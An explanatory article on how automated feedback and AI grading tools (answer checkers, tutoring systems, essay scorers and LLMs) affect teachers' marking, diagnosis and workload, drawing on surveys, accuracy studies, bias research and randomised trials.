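# How Automated Feedback in Classrooms Changes What Teachers Do

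## What teachers do when they correct practice work

In automated feedback, software corrects students' work. A program checks a sum, underlines a grammar mistake or comments on an essay, and the student sees the result without waiting for the teacher. The programs range from quizzes that check answers against a key to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can draft comments on any text.

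Advocates of automated feedback expect teachers to use the time it saves to find out what each student misunderstands. Critics reply that teachers find this out largely by marking, the British word for correcting and grading, so teachers who stop marking will know their students less well. The disagreement is hard to settle while "marking" refers to several different activities.

### The parts of a correction

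A teacher of English as a foreign language might ask students to put the verbs in twenty sentences into the past tense. One student writes "goed", "buyed" and "thinked" among the answers. The teacher judges each answer right or wrong and explains the errors, probably by writing "went" above "goed" and adding that the verb is irregular. The teacher then records a score of 13 out of 20. So far the teacher has given drill feedback, the correction of repetitive practice work, which someone with a good command of English could do without knowing the students.

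The teacher may also notice that all seven errors fall on irregular verbs and use that to decide what to teach next, though often teachers do neither. Suppose a classmate also scored 13, but wrote "go", "buy" and "walk", and used the past tense only where the sentence contained a word like "yesterday". The corrections on the two pages look much alike. But the first student has learned a rule and applied it too widely, and needs practice with irregular forms, while the second doesn't yet understand when to use the past tense. Noticing the pattern and deciding what to teach make up diagnosis, which means working out why a student makes an error and what teaching would remove the cause.

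Drill feedback and diagnosis overlap when teachers explain errors and when they read student work. A teacher can explain an error by stating the right form, which requires no knowledge of the student, or by showing a particular student why a rule they trusted has failed, which depends on knowing the student. Reading serves both purposes because a teacher who reads work to correct it also notices patterns in it. If software does the reading, the teacher has to learn about those patterns another way, and much of the disagreement over automated feedback is about whether that works as well.

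Formative assessment means checking students' work during learning to decide what to teach next, rather than to award a grade. *Inside the Black Box*, Black and Wiliam's 1998 summary of a large research review, counts assessment as formative only when someone uses the evidence to adapt the teaching. Under this definition, correcting exercises is not formative if the next lesson goes ahead exactly as planned. Wiliam's broader 2011 definition, reproduced in MESHGuides' *Evidence about Assessment for Learning*, allows students and their classmates to be the ones who use the evidence, and requires that decisions about the next steps are likely to be better than they would have been without it. Feedback from a program could then be formative without passing through the teacher, provided the student acts on it.

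Black and Wiliam reviewed about 580 articles and chapters. They reported that experiments in strengthening formative assessment typically raised test scores by 0.4 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a large gain in education. A gain of 0.4 would lift an average pupil to the level of the top 35% of the comparison group. However, the experiments used a variety of methods, and Black and Wiliam say only that the successes were due "at least in part" to formative assessment.

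Black and Wiliam reported that teachers in ordinary classrooms put collecting marks for their records ahead of analysing work to find out what pupils needed to learn. Many teachers could predict how pupils would do in external tests but still knew too little about their learning needs. Black and Wiliam add that this is not true of many schools, and their evidence is now almost thirty years old. Still, it complicates the critics' case. Marking by hand gives teachers a chance to diagnose what pupils need, but many, with thirty pupils and records to keep, did not take it. A fair comparison would therefore set software against the marking teachers actually do.

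### Routine and nonroutine tasks

The idea that software will push teachers from drill feedback towards diagnosis has a counterpart in labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked how computers change the mix of tasks in a job. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code, even if people do it easily every day. They predict that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication.

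A short formula carries the argument. Write *R* for people's routine work, *C* for the work of computers and *N* for people's nonroutine work. Output is then

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket, *R* and *C* simply add up, so a unit of computer work can stand in for a unit of human routine work. *N* sits outside and multiplies the result. The extra output from one more unit of nonroutine work is β × ((*R* + *C*)/*N*)^(1−β), which grows as *C* grows. Cheaper computing therefore lowers what a person can earn by routine work and raises the return on the nonroutine kind, and workers shift accordingly. In a school, *R* would be checking verb endings and *N* would be working out why a student gets them wrong.

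American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction fairly well. Autor and his co-authors compared 470 occupations in the 1977 and 1991 editions of the government's dictionary of job descriptions. They found that occupations that adopted computers faster lost more routine cognitive work and gained more nonroutine interactive work. These changes happened within existing occupations, and advocates of automated feedback expect the same of teaching. The evidence is a correlation across occupations, though, and teaching differs from the model in important ways.

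The model assumes that workers choose tasks according to what they pay, but a salaried teacher earns the same whether a freed hour goes to a struggling student, paperwork or sleep. The model also treats routine work as the same input whether a person or a program does it. That may be true of a legal search, but a teacher who receives a score from a program may not know that the student wrote "goed", an error she would have remembered if she had checked the page herself. The range of tasks that software can do has also grown since 2003, when language software still could not handle idioms and ungrammatical sentences, both of which are common in student essays. LLMs learn patterns from examples, without anyone writing out the rules, and can now comment on essays. "Routine" therefore has to include tasks that software can handle through learned patterns as well as through rules. Whether diagnosis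 will remain beyond software is an open question.

### The hopeful claim, link by link

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, has put both sides of the case. In a commentary on AI in marking, the OECD reports the proponents' argument that instant assessment of grammar, coherence and structure lets teachers spend more time planning lessons and mentoring students. Spelled out in full, the argument is a chain with four links:

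1. The software corrects practice work well enough.
2. This saves the teacher time.
3. The time goes to individual students.
4. The teacher then diagnoses their difficulties better.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A program may write fluent comments that are wrong, or it may be right nearly always and still save no time because the teacher feels bound to check everything. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that in a survey of teachers in England by the polling service Teacher Tapp, 35% of those who did not use AI thought it would save no time because its output needs checking.

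Figures from Singapore show why the third link shouldn't be taken for granted. Tushara reports in *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer* that teachers there spent 6.4 hours a week on marking in 2024, down from 7.5 in 2018. Over the same period, lesson preparation rose from 7.3 hours to 8.2, and the working week grew from 46 hours to 47.3. Singapore's education ministry has invested in automated marking, but the figures cannot show whether software caused the fall, and some of the extra preparation may well have helped individual students. They do show that marking time can fall without the week getting shorter or class time getting longer. An experiment with essay-marking software in Brazilian schools tests more directly where the time goes.

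At the fourth and last link, ten extra minutes with a student are of little use for diagnosis if the teacher spends them repeating the explanation that failed the first time. The critics' best argument applies here, and it holds even if the software has no faults. The OECD commentary warns that teachers who outsource assessment may lose their understanding of what their students can do. If so, success at the first link could weaken the fourth, because a more reliable program gives a teacher less reason to look at the work.

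### How long teachers spend marking

Full-time lower secondary teachers spend an average of 9% of their working time marking and correcting, compared with 43% teaching, 14% planning lessons and 6% on general administration, according to the OECD's *The demands of teaching*. That 9% is the most marking time software could save. The best international figures come from the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which covered 55 education systems in its 2024 round.

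That 9% converts only roughly into hours, because the OECD calculates it from the sum of the hours that teachers report for each task, and that sum can exceed the working week they report. Nine percent of the average 41-hour week that Tushara gives is a little under four hours. If software took over all the marking and a teacher with a hundred students spent all the time saved on them, each student would get just over two minutes per week. The teacher could do much more by giving all that time to a handful of students in difficulty.

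Some teachers have far more to gain from automated feedback than the average suggests, because they spend more of their time marking. Marking takes over 13% of teachers' working time in Morocco and Portugal. In Australia, AITSL (2026), the national institute for teaching and school leadership, reports that 23% of full-time secondary classroom teachers spend ten hours or more a week on it, compared with 11% of primary teachers. Between 2018 and 2024, marking time rose in 16 of the education systems in TALIS and fell in six. Across OECD systems, 40% of teachers say too much marking is a source of stress. More of them, 52%, say the same of administrative work, although it takes less of their time.

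*Working lives of teachers and leaders* (IFF Research and UCL Institute of Education, 2026), England's official survey, reports that 38% of teachers and middle leaders thought they spent too long on marking in 2025, down from 43% a year earlier. It gives no figure for marking hours. Among secondary teachers, the share who thought marking took too long was 55% in English and in history, 54% in computer science and in biology, 31% in maths and 19% in music. Essays probably explain part of this variation, but not all of it, since the share was also high in computer science and biology. Much of the demand for relief thus comes from subjects where a correct answer can take many forms and an answer key helps least.

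### How many teachers use AI

Most American teachers have now tried AI for some part of their work. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*, reports that the share in the EdWeek Research Center's surveys was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a nationally representative poll of 545 teachers in spring 2026, it was 62%. In England, Wespieser found that by autumn 2025 most teachers used AI every week and only 12% had never used it for schoolwork.

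Few teachers use AI to correct work. Of the American teachers in the Ipsos poll who had used AI, 69% had made quizzes, study guides or other classroom materials with it, and 15% had used it for grading or written feedback. That 15% amounts to about 9% of all teachers. The OECD's figures for 2024 give a similar share. About a third of teachers used AI, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, or roughly one teacher in twelve overall. Countries vary enormously, and in Uzbekistan 85% of the teachers who used AI marked with it.

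The English figure, 46% of users, is much higher than the American one. But Wespieser describes this use as limited in depth and concludes that most use of AI is outside marking, so the 46% probably includes many teachers who have tried it only once or twice. All these counts may also miss older kinds of automated feedback, because a maths teacher whose homework platform has checked answers for ten years may not think of it as AI when answering a survey.

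Schools have mostly let teachers decide whether to use AI for grading and feedback. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers in early 2026, 58% had no guidance on this (Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Where guidance existed, it discouraged AI more often for grading than for any other task, but it did so for only 10% of the teachers who had guidance. *Teaching With AI* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) reports that 94% of educators in one American district use AI in some capacity, but they use it less for grading, feedback and analyzing student work than for planning lessons and writing to parents.

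## How software marks practice work and where it goes wrong

Advocates start from the claim that software corrects practice work well enough. How true this is depends a lot on the tool, because tools do different parts of the teacher's job and make different mistakes. Most tools fall into four groups: answer checkers, intelligent tutoring systems, automated writing evaluation (AWE) systems that score measured features of a text, and LLMs that work from a rubric (a written list of what earns marks).

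### Answer checking

An answer checker compares a student's answer with a prewritten key and returns right or wrong, usually with a total and sometimes with a stored comment. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s.

Such a program would judge and record answers to the twenty past-tense sentences almost perfectly. It marks "goed" wrong because it doesn't match "went", and it won't miss the error on the thirtieth page, as a tired teacher might. Its mistakes come from the answer key. If the key lists only "went", the program rejects "did go", and if the key contains an error, everyone who answered that question correctly loses the mark.

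The software is weaker at explaining errors. It can display the right form, and the exercise writer can attach a comment to an expected wrong answer, such as a note on irregular verbs for "goed". But the two students who scored 13 out of 20 for different reasons look the same in the results. The teacher can tell them apart only by opening their answers or using software that sorts errors by type.

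### Step checking

An intelligent tutoring system checks a student's working as well as the answer. In the classic design, its makers write rules for correct steps and for common errors. Suppose a student solving 3(x + 4) = 21 writes 3x + 4 = 21 as the next line. None of the rules for correct steps produces that line, but the rule for multiplying only the first term in the bracket does, so the system gives the student a hint about the 4. A program that checks only final answers could only mark x = 17/3 wrong.

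The system also estimates which skills the student has learned. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, stores a probability for each skill and updates it after every step. Say the probability that a student can expand brackets stands at 0.4. Assume also that students who have the skill still slip one time in ten, and that students who lack it get the step right by luck one time in five. After a correct step, the new probability is

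(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

After a wrong step it would be about 0.08. The system then adds a little for what the student may have learned from the practice and uses the result to choose the next problem.

Step checking therefore covers judging, recording and a good deal of explaining, and it begins diagnosis by locating the step that failed. It doesn't establish why the student multiplied only one term, which might be due to haste or a misunderstanding of brackets. The software may also mark a valid method as wrong if its makers didn't anticipate it, and it gives only a general hint when a student makes an error they didn't plan for. Writing the rules takes a lot of work, so these systems are most common in mathematics and other subjects with well-defined steps.

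An LLM could generate the hints without anyone writing rules, but results so far are poor. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which half of LLM maths-tutoring dialogues contained mistakes and reviewers rejected 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints. Newer models are much better at solving problems, but recognising what a student did wrong is a different task, and being good at solving problems may even make a model worse at it.

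In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models released in 2025 2,030 images of students' written and drawn answers to maths problems, and compared the models' descriptions with those of teachers. All the models did worst on questions about whether the student was right and what the error was. They were also 6 to 10 percentage points worse at just describing what was on the page when the student had made a mistake than when a student had solved the same problem correctly. This gap remained after one of the researchers redrew 336 of the answers neatly, so messy handwriting wasn't the main reason. In four models that the researchers examined more closely, about three in ten of the wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what students with correct solutions had drawn. The models seem to fill in the right answer where the student didn't give it, which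 is a serious fault in a tool for finding errors.

### Scoring by measured features

Essays have no key. The older kind of AWE gets round this by predicting the score a human would give. It takes in an essay and measures things a computer can count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, describe the first such system, Project Essay Grade of 1966, which used word count, sentence length and punctuation. In outline, it computed

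score = *a* + *b*₁ × (words) + *b*₂ × (sentence length) + *b*₃ × (punctuation) + …

and chose the weights so that the results came as close as possible to human scores on a set of essays that people had already marked. Later systems such as *e-rater* measure many more features and fit them with machine learning. Out comes a score, and in classroom products usually a set of comments on spelling, grammar and style as well.

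Researchers usually measure how well such scores match human ones with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O* / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*.

Here *i* is the human score, *j* the machine's, *O* the number of essays with that pair of scores, and *E* the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives about 0. Because the difference is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Test developers commonly require at least 0.70 before they let a program score on its own.

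Scores based only on an essay's length can agree with human raters nearly as well as two human raters agree with each other. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) took 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They used 100 of the essays to work out which lengths went with which scores, then scored the rest by length alone. Agreement with the human raters was 0.688, compared with 0.745 between two human raters on essays from this collection.

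Students who have more to say tend to write more, so length can stand in for quality as long as nobody writes for the program. Learning that padding raises the score harms students. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers knew well before LLMs that automated scores could match human ones while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. Feature-based AWE can thus handle surface errors and give a rough overall score, but a false claim in a well-formed sentence doesn't lower that score, and a score based on one type of assignment may not carry over to another.

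### Scores from an LLM

An LLM needs no training on marked essays. The teacher, or a product the teacher uses, supplies instructions, a rubric and the student's text, and the model generates a score, a comment or both. It is the only one of the four kinds that can comment on the content of almost any assignment. It is also the hardest to inspect, because the model generates text that is likely to follow from its input, and the reason it gives for a score may not be what produced the score.

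Results vary so widely that "how accurate are LLMs?" has no single answer. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. Rangel and Davalos narrowed the question by giving 22 recent models the same rubric, the same instructions and essays from the same sample:

| Scores compared with human raters' | QWK |
|---|---|
| Best of 18 models that anyone can download | 0.604 |
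| Essay length alone, calibrated on 100 marked essays | 0.688 |
| Three best downloadable models plus essay length, calibrated the same way | 0.758 |
| Second human rater | 0.745 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 essays | 0.748 |

The best commercial model agreed with the human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other, though with only 50 essays its true agreement with them could be anywhere between 0.59 and 0.85. Downloadable models matter because schools often aren't allowed to send students' writing to outside companies. Bigger downloadable models weren't reliably better. Price is hardly an obstacle, since scoring 150 essays with these models cost between two cents and about a dollar.

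The downloadable models ranked essays better than they scored them. Their scores bunched in the middle, with essays that humans gave a 6 averaging 4.0 and those that humans gave a 1 averaging 2.15. The models also gave much less credit for length than the human raters did, which is why combining their scores with essay length helped so much.

Corsi and colleagues found the same bunching in older students' work. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked out of 100. When the staff's marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks differed by only about three. The models gave nearly 12 marks too many to work that staff had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work. Combining the models didn't fix this, because they tended to be wrong about the same assignments in the same direction.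 Neither an explicit instruction to avoid bunching nor the university's full rubric helped any of the models, and the rubric made Gemini's marks clearly worse.

Human markers also disagree with each other, so their marks aren't a fixed standard. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers in psychology that range from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, inside that range, but 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, just below it. A school can't assume that a tool that did well elsewhere will do well on its own assignments.

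Bunching marks toward the middle is about the worst pattern of error for a teacher who wants to know who needs help. Even when the average error is only a few marks, it falls mostly on the strongest and weakest students, so a student who is far behind looks nearly average.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which LLMs scored children's short written answers. How hard a question was for human markers did not predict how well the models did, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models. Many of the studies used models that are now old, so the error rates will be out of date. The mismatch is still a reason for teachers not to rely on what they find easy to mark when deciding what to hand over to software.

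### Comments from an LLM

Students often like LLM comments as much as human ones. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment at a German university in which trainee teachers received comments from either their instructor or an LLM, without knowing which, and found the two about equally helpful and motivating. Such ratings are weak evidence of quality, though, because a student can't easily tell when a comment has missed the main problem. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) cites studies in which LLM feedback often failed to find the error, or reported errors that weren't there.

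Automated comments can be accurate but narrow. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared comments from six models with 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers had written on 448 essays. They excluded wrong or irrelevant comments and sorted the rest by what the student would have to do. Mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, accounted for 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. A smaller share of the models' comments called for reconsidering an idea or reconciling two parts of an argument. Prompting the models for more variety mostly produced new wording for the same kinds of request.

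This both supports and weakens the advocates' case. Mechanical fixes are the kind of drill feedback they want to hand over to software, and the teacher could add the rest. But a page full of fluent comments looks complete, so the teacher may not know that anything is missing.

### Bias

LLM comments also change with what the model is told about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and asked for feedback. They repeated the request with one added sentence describing the student, for example as Black, white, female, unmotivated or learning English. The essays stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the comments had to come from the added sentence.

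Essays labeled "Black" drew more praise and less criticism than the same essays labeled "white". The feedback used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. Essays labeled "Hispanic" or "English language learner" got more corrections of grammar and formal English. Students described in the prompt as high achievers got suggestions for developing their arguments, while those described as low achievers got curt corrections.

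Praise can encourage, but a student who is told only that her story is powerful doesn't learn that her second paragraph has no evidence. It is also a problem for diagnosis when one student is told about a weakness and another with the same weakness is not.

The study measured which words the models used, not whether students wrote worse as a result. The models, among them GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are several generations old. The study had no comparison group of human teachers, although earlier research has found that teachers, too, sometimes hold back criticism from minority students. Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, and when the researchers used only names that suggest a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The larger risk, as The Hechinger Report notes in its story on the study, is that learning platforms already store such information and may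 pass it to the model without the teacher doing anything.

Bias can also make marking harsher. Hardy submitted the same third-grader's writing to ChatGPT twice, changing only the label "White" to "Black", and the score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. This could be chance, because a chatbot's answers vary between runs and Hardy got only one for each label. Either way, a teacher who asks only once might get the lower score.

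### Nineteen teachers in Washington State

Controlled comparisons don't show what teachers think of marking software when they use it in a normal week. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of Washington ran a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a platform that drafts rubrics, scores work and writes comments. Nineteen secondary teachers of subjects from Spanish to engineering used it for assessment, and their students handed in 936 pieces of work.

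The teachers valued the comments but distrusted the scores. Tian and colleagues report that one teacher set an assignment worth 10 points and found that some students had been marked out of 20. Other teachers saw the program deduct points for things that weren't in the rubric. The comments came quickly, whereas one English teacher's students had previously waited two to three weeks for feedback. Many teachers treated the comments as a first draft to edit. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 57% called the feedback clear and actionable, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% found it incorrect or misleading. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report on the pilot, adds that the platform had trouble with diagrams and technical reasoning in mathematics.

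A science teacher asked the class whether AI could grade all their work, and they said no. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," the teacher said. The teacher also admitted that the program's feedback seemed better than the teacher's own. Students apparently expect marking to show that someone has read their work, and a program's comments don't show that even when they are better.

Staff of the company that makes Colleague AI co-wrote both reports, the teachers were paid volunteers, and the findings rest mainly on the teachers' own accounts. All of this would tend to make the product look better, so the complaints about scores are probably the most reliable part.

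### FeedbackWriter

A randomised trial at the University of Michigan tested AI feedback that a teaching assistant reviews before students see it. Lu and colleagues built the system, FeedbackWriter, for an introductory economics course whose essays have detailed rubrics. For each rubric item, GPT-4o picks out the relevant sentences, assesses whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment, usually a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer. The teaching assistant can adopt, edit or discard each suggestion. The comment box starts empty, so students see a suggestion only if the teaching assistant adds it.

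The trial covered 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, together with their class sections, to either FeedbackWriter or a version that looked the same but lacked AI suggestions. Both groups had the rubric and a bank of comments from earlier years. The groups switched versions for the second essay. Students wrote a draft, received feedback and handed in a revision.

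Students' revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher on the rubric when the feedback was written with the AI's help. That is a difference of 0.50 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 70th. But the two groups did equally well on a test of the same economics after the revision.

The study may overstate the effect on revisions because the researchers scored the essays with the same GPT-4o procedure that generated the suggestions, so the feedback steered students towards the scoring criteria. They chose this method chiefly because the assistants' own grades varied a great deal. An expert who checked 60 essays for them agreed with 84.6% of the program's judgements. Part of the gain is probably real, because the assistants also gave more feedback with the tool. On the first draft of the first essay, they wrote an average of 10.5 comments with it and 6.6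 without it.

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest. They may have missed some errors, so this figure is only a rough measure of accuracy. They reversed far fewer judgements when the rubric was more precise. On first drafts, they reversed nearly five per essay in the first assignment and fewer than one in the second, which had the more precise rubric.

The assistants' edits show that the program missed how errors were related. It marked each item separately, so a student who had confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded could get several comments on the same misunderstanding. Some assistants, who could diagnose the misunderstanding because they had read the essay, replaced these comments with a single one about the underlying idea.

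### What the teacher still has to check

A teacher who uses an answer checker mainly needs to check the answer key. The key may be wrong if most of the class missed a question, or if good students all gave the same "wrong" answer. The teacher then needs to read the answers of any student whose score is low or surprising, because the total doesn't show what kind of errors the student made.

A student using a tutoring system can reach the right line by asking for hints until the system shows it, so the teacher should ask the student to explain a step or do a similar problem on paper. When the system keeps marking a capable student wrong on a step, the teacher should look at the student's working, because the method may be valid but missing from the system's rules.

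Automated writing evaluation (AWE) that scores essays by counting features leaves the teacher to judge whether an essay is true, relevant and well argued. Short essays with a good idea and long essays without one deserve particular attention, because counting is most misleading for them.

A teacher using an LLM has much more to check. The teacher has to compare the comments with the text, look for errors the model missed, and consider whether a student needs something other than another mechanical fix. Scores need checking most at the top and bottom of the class. Rangel and Davalos could correct much of the bunching in scores with as few as 25 human-scored essays, but a teacher with a class of thirty who marks 25 by hand has few left to automate. Information about race, language or motivation should stay out of the prompt unless there is a good reason to include it, and on a commercial platform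 the teacher may have to ask what the product adds to the prompt without showing it.

Mei Tan, the lead author of the bias study, told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review comments before students get them. According to the same article, this removes the instant response, one of the tool's main attractions. A thorough review also requires reading the essay, which is most of the work the teacher hoped to hand over, so whether an LLM saves time depends largely on how long checking takes.

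## How much of the teacher's time automated feedback saves

Automated feedback saves time only if the marking it replaces took longer than the checking and preparation it adds. Written as a sum:

net saving = (pieces marked before × minutes each) − (pieces marked now × (checking minutes + share needing edits × editing minutes)) − set-up time

Set-up includes writing a rubric, uploading the work and marking a few samples to show the software what the teacher wants.

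### A worked example

Suppose a teacher marks 120 short essays by hand at 5 minutes each, which takes 600 minutes. If software drafts the comments instead, suppose the teacher spends 2 minutes checking each essay against its comments and 3 more minutes editing the comments on 30% of the essays. That averages 2.9 minutes per essay. With 30 minutes of set-up, the total is 120 × 2.9 + 30 = 378 minutes, so the teacher saves 222 minutes.

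These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Minutes with software | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 378 | 222 |
| 60% of essays need editing instead of 30% | 486 | 114 |
| The essays belong to four assignments, each with its own set-up | 468 | 132 |
| Checking takes 4 minutes instead of 2 | 618 | −18 |
| The teacher sets 180 essays instead of 120 | 552 | 48 |

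Doubling the share of essays that need editing cuts the time the teacher saves by about half, while doubling the checking time eliminates the saving, because every essay needs checking. A teacher who reads 250 words a minute would use all of the two minutes allowed for checking just to read a 500-word essay, leaving no time to compare it with the comments.

The last row shows what happens when the teacher sets more essays because marking takes less time. At 180 essays most of the saving is gone, and at about 197 there is none. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the comparison. Marking 180 essays by hand would have taken 900 minutes, so by that standard the software saves 348 minutes, and students write and get comments on 50% more essays. But the teacher's week is only 48 minutes shorter than it used to be. Companies that sell marking software have good reason to quote the 348 minutes.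 The 48 minutes matter more for the advocates' argument, because time spent on extra essays can't also go to individual students.

An answer checker saves a larger share of marking time than essay feedback software does. If a page of twenty past-tense sentences takes a minute to mark by hand, 120 pages take two hours. Writing the key and looking over the class results might take twenty minutes, so the software would save an hour and forty minutes. Essays take longer to mark, so there is more time to save, but the software's feedback on them needs much more checking. English and history teachers therefore can't count on the savings that a maths teacher gets from a quiz platform.

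### Estimates from the makers of grading software

Makers of grading platforms have reported large time savings, but some of these figures come from a calculation like the one above rather than from timing anyone. *Edhivo* (2026), which describes a platform for university courses, reports a saving of over 8 hours on an assessment with 200 students, assuming the instructor needs 2.5 minutes to check each student's work. These figures imply that grading by hand takes about five minutes per student. If checking took four minutes, the saving would drop to a little over three hours. The software costs less than 55 cents for all 200 students, so nearly all of the cost of using it is the instructor's time.

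*Pensieve Grader* (2025) reports savings of 40% to 80% for a platform that grades handwritten answers in science and mathematics. The platform attaches a confidence level to each grade, and the instructor reviews the answers where confidence is low. With *I* students, *J* problems and an average of *t* minutes per answer, grading by hand takes *t* × *I* × *J* minutes. With the software, the estimate is

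*t* × (*IJ* − *c*),

where *c* is the number of answers that the software graded both correctly and with high confidence. The share of time saved is therefore *c*/*IJ*.

This estimate allows no time for the *c* correct answers, as if the instructor could go straight to the mistakes. But roughly 5% of the high-confidence grades may be wrong, and she can't tell which ones without looking at the others too. In practice she would either check more answers and save less time, or let some wrong grades through.

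Teachers can also save time by grading similar answers together. Lecturers at two Singapore universities use Gradescope, which scans handwritten answers and groups similar ones so that the lecturer can give every answer in a group the same grade, according to The Star's *Lecturers at four Singapore universities use AI to grade students' work* (2026). If 120 answers fall into 20 groups, the lecturer makes 20 grading decisions instead of 120. This suits mathematics and physics, where many students write nearly the same lines of working. It would help much less with essays, since no two are alike.

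### An experiment that timed the work

Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues timed graders in a semester-long randomised experiment in a university machine learning course (*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, 2026). All 11 teaching assistants who graded for the course took part, along with 88 students. The assistants graded written homework by hand, using the instructors' rubrics. Comments on answers were optional, and assistants had rarely written them in earlier years.

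After grading an answer, the assistant clicked a button labelled "Done Grading". For about half the answers, a draft comment from an LLM then appeared, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups for each assignment and alternated which group's answers got drafts from one question to the next. A single assistant graded all the answers to a question, so the comparison was always between answers graded by the same person. The software logged how long the assistant spent on the comment after clicking the button.

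The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22% to about 32%. Students also got an average of 40 more characters of feedback per answer, counting answers without a comment as zero. But the assistants spent an average of 10.55 seconds longer per answer on this stage, which adds up to about four hours of extra work for the team over the roughly 1,400 answers with drafts.

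The paper gives the p-value for this increase in time as 0.012 in the abstract and the results table, but as 0.12 in the main text. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drafts really had no effect.) The 0.12 is evidently a misprint, because the 95% confidence interval of 2.35 to 18.76 seconds excludes zero, which means the p-value must be below 0.05. The estimate is also about two and a half times its standard error of 4.19 seconds, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.012. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

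The assistants probably spent some of the added time on comments they would otherwise have skipped. Among answers that received a comment, they took 25 seconds longer when they had a draft, but the interval runs from 6 seconds less to 56 seconds more, so the difference could be chance. This comparison is also less reliable because the drafts changed which answers the assistants chose to comment on. Still, it gives no evidence that drafts made comments quicker to produce.

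The interviews suggest why. One assistant said it took longer to proofread the draft and make sure that the error it pointed out was real. Another sometimes found it faster to work without drafts because they needed so much editing. Near the end of the semester, a third stopped reading them to get the grading done. The assistants used the draft in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last. They also wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts.

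The extra time had some benefits. Three experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had started from a draft. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the other one in 4, usually by a small margin and because it was more specific. Students rated the two kinds equally useful. For 3.9% of the answers with drafts, the assistants said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft, and several recalled drafts that pointed out errors they had missed. Going back to correct a grade improves the grading but takes more time.

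This course had little feedback time to save, because most answers had previously received no comment. A teacher who already comments on every essay has more to save. The assistants also did all the grading themselves before they saw any draft feedback, so the experiment can't show what happens when software grades as well. It does show that people may give more feedback when it takes less time to write. The assistants who used FeedbackWriter at the University of Michigan also gave more.

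### Two English trials of lesson planning

Two much larger randomised trials, both in English schools, found that AI did save teachers time on lesson planning, but neither measured marking. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, commissioned both trials, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated them.

The first trial, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024), followed 259 science teachers from 68 schools for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Teachers in half the schools used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. Teachers in the other schools agreed to avoid generative AI. All the teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly online diary. Those in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes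 for the others, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31%.

A panel of science teachers who didn't know the purpose of the study found no difference in quality between the two groups' materials. Poet and Aston caution in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers sent in fewer samples than the evaluators had hoped for and probably picked the ones they were happiest with.

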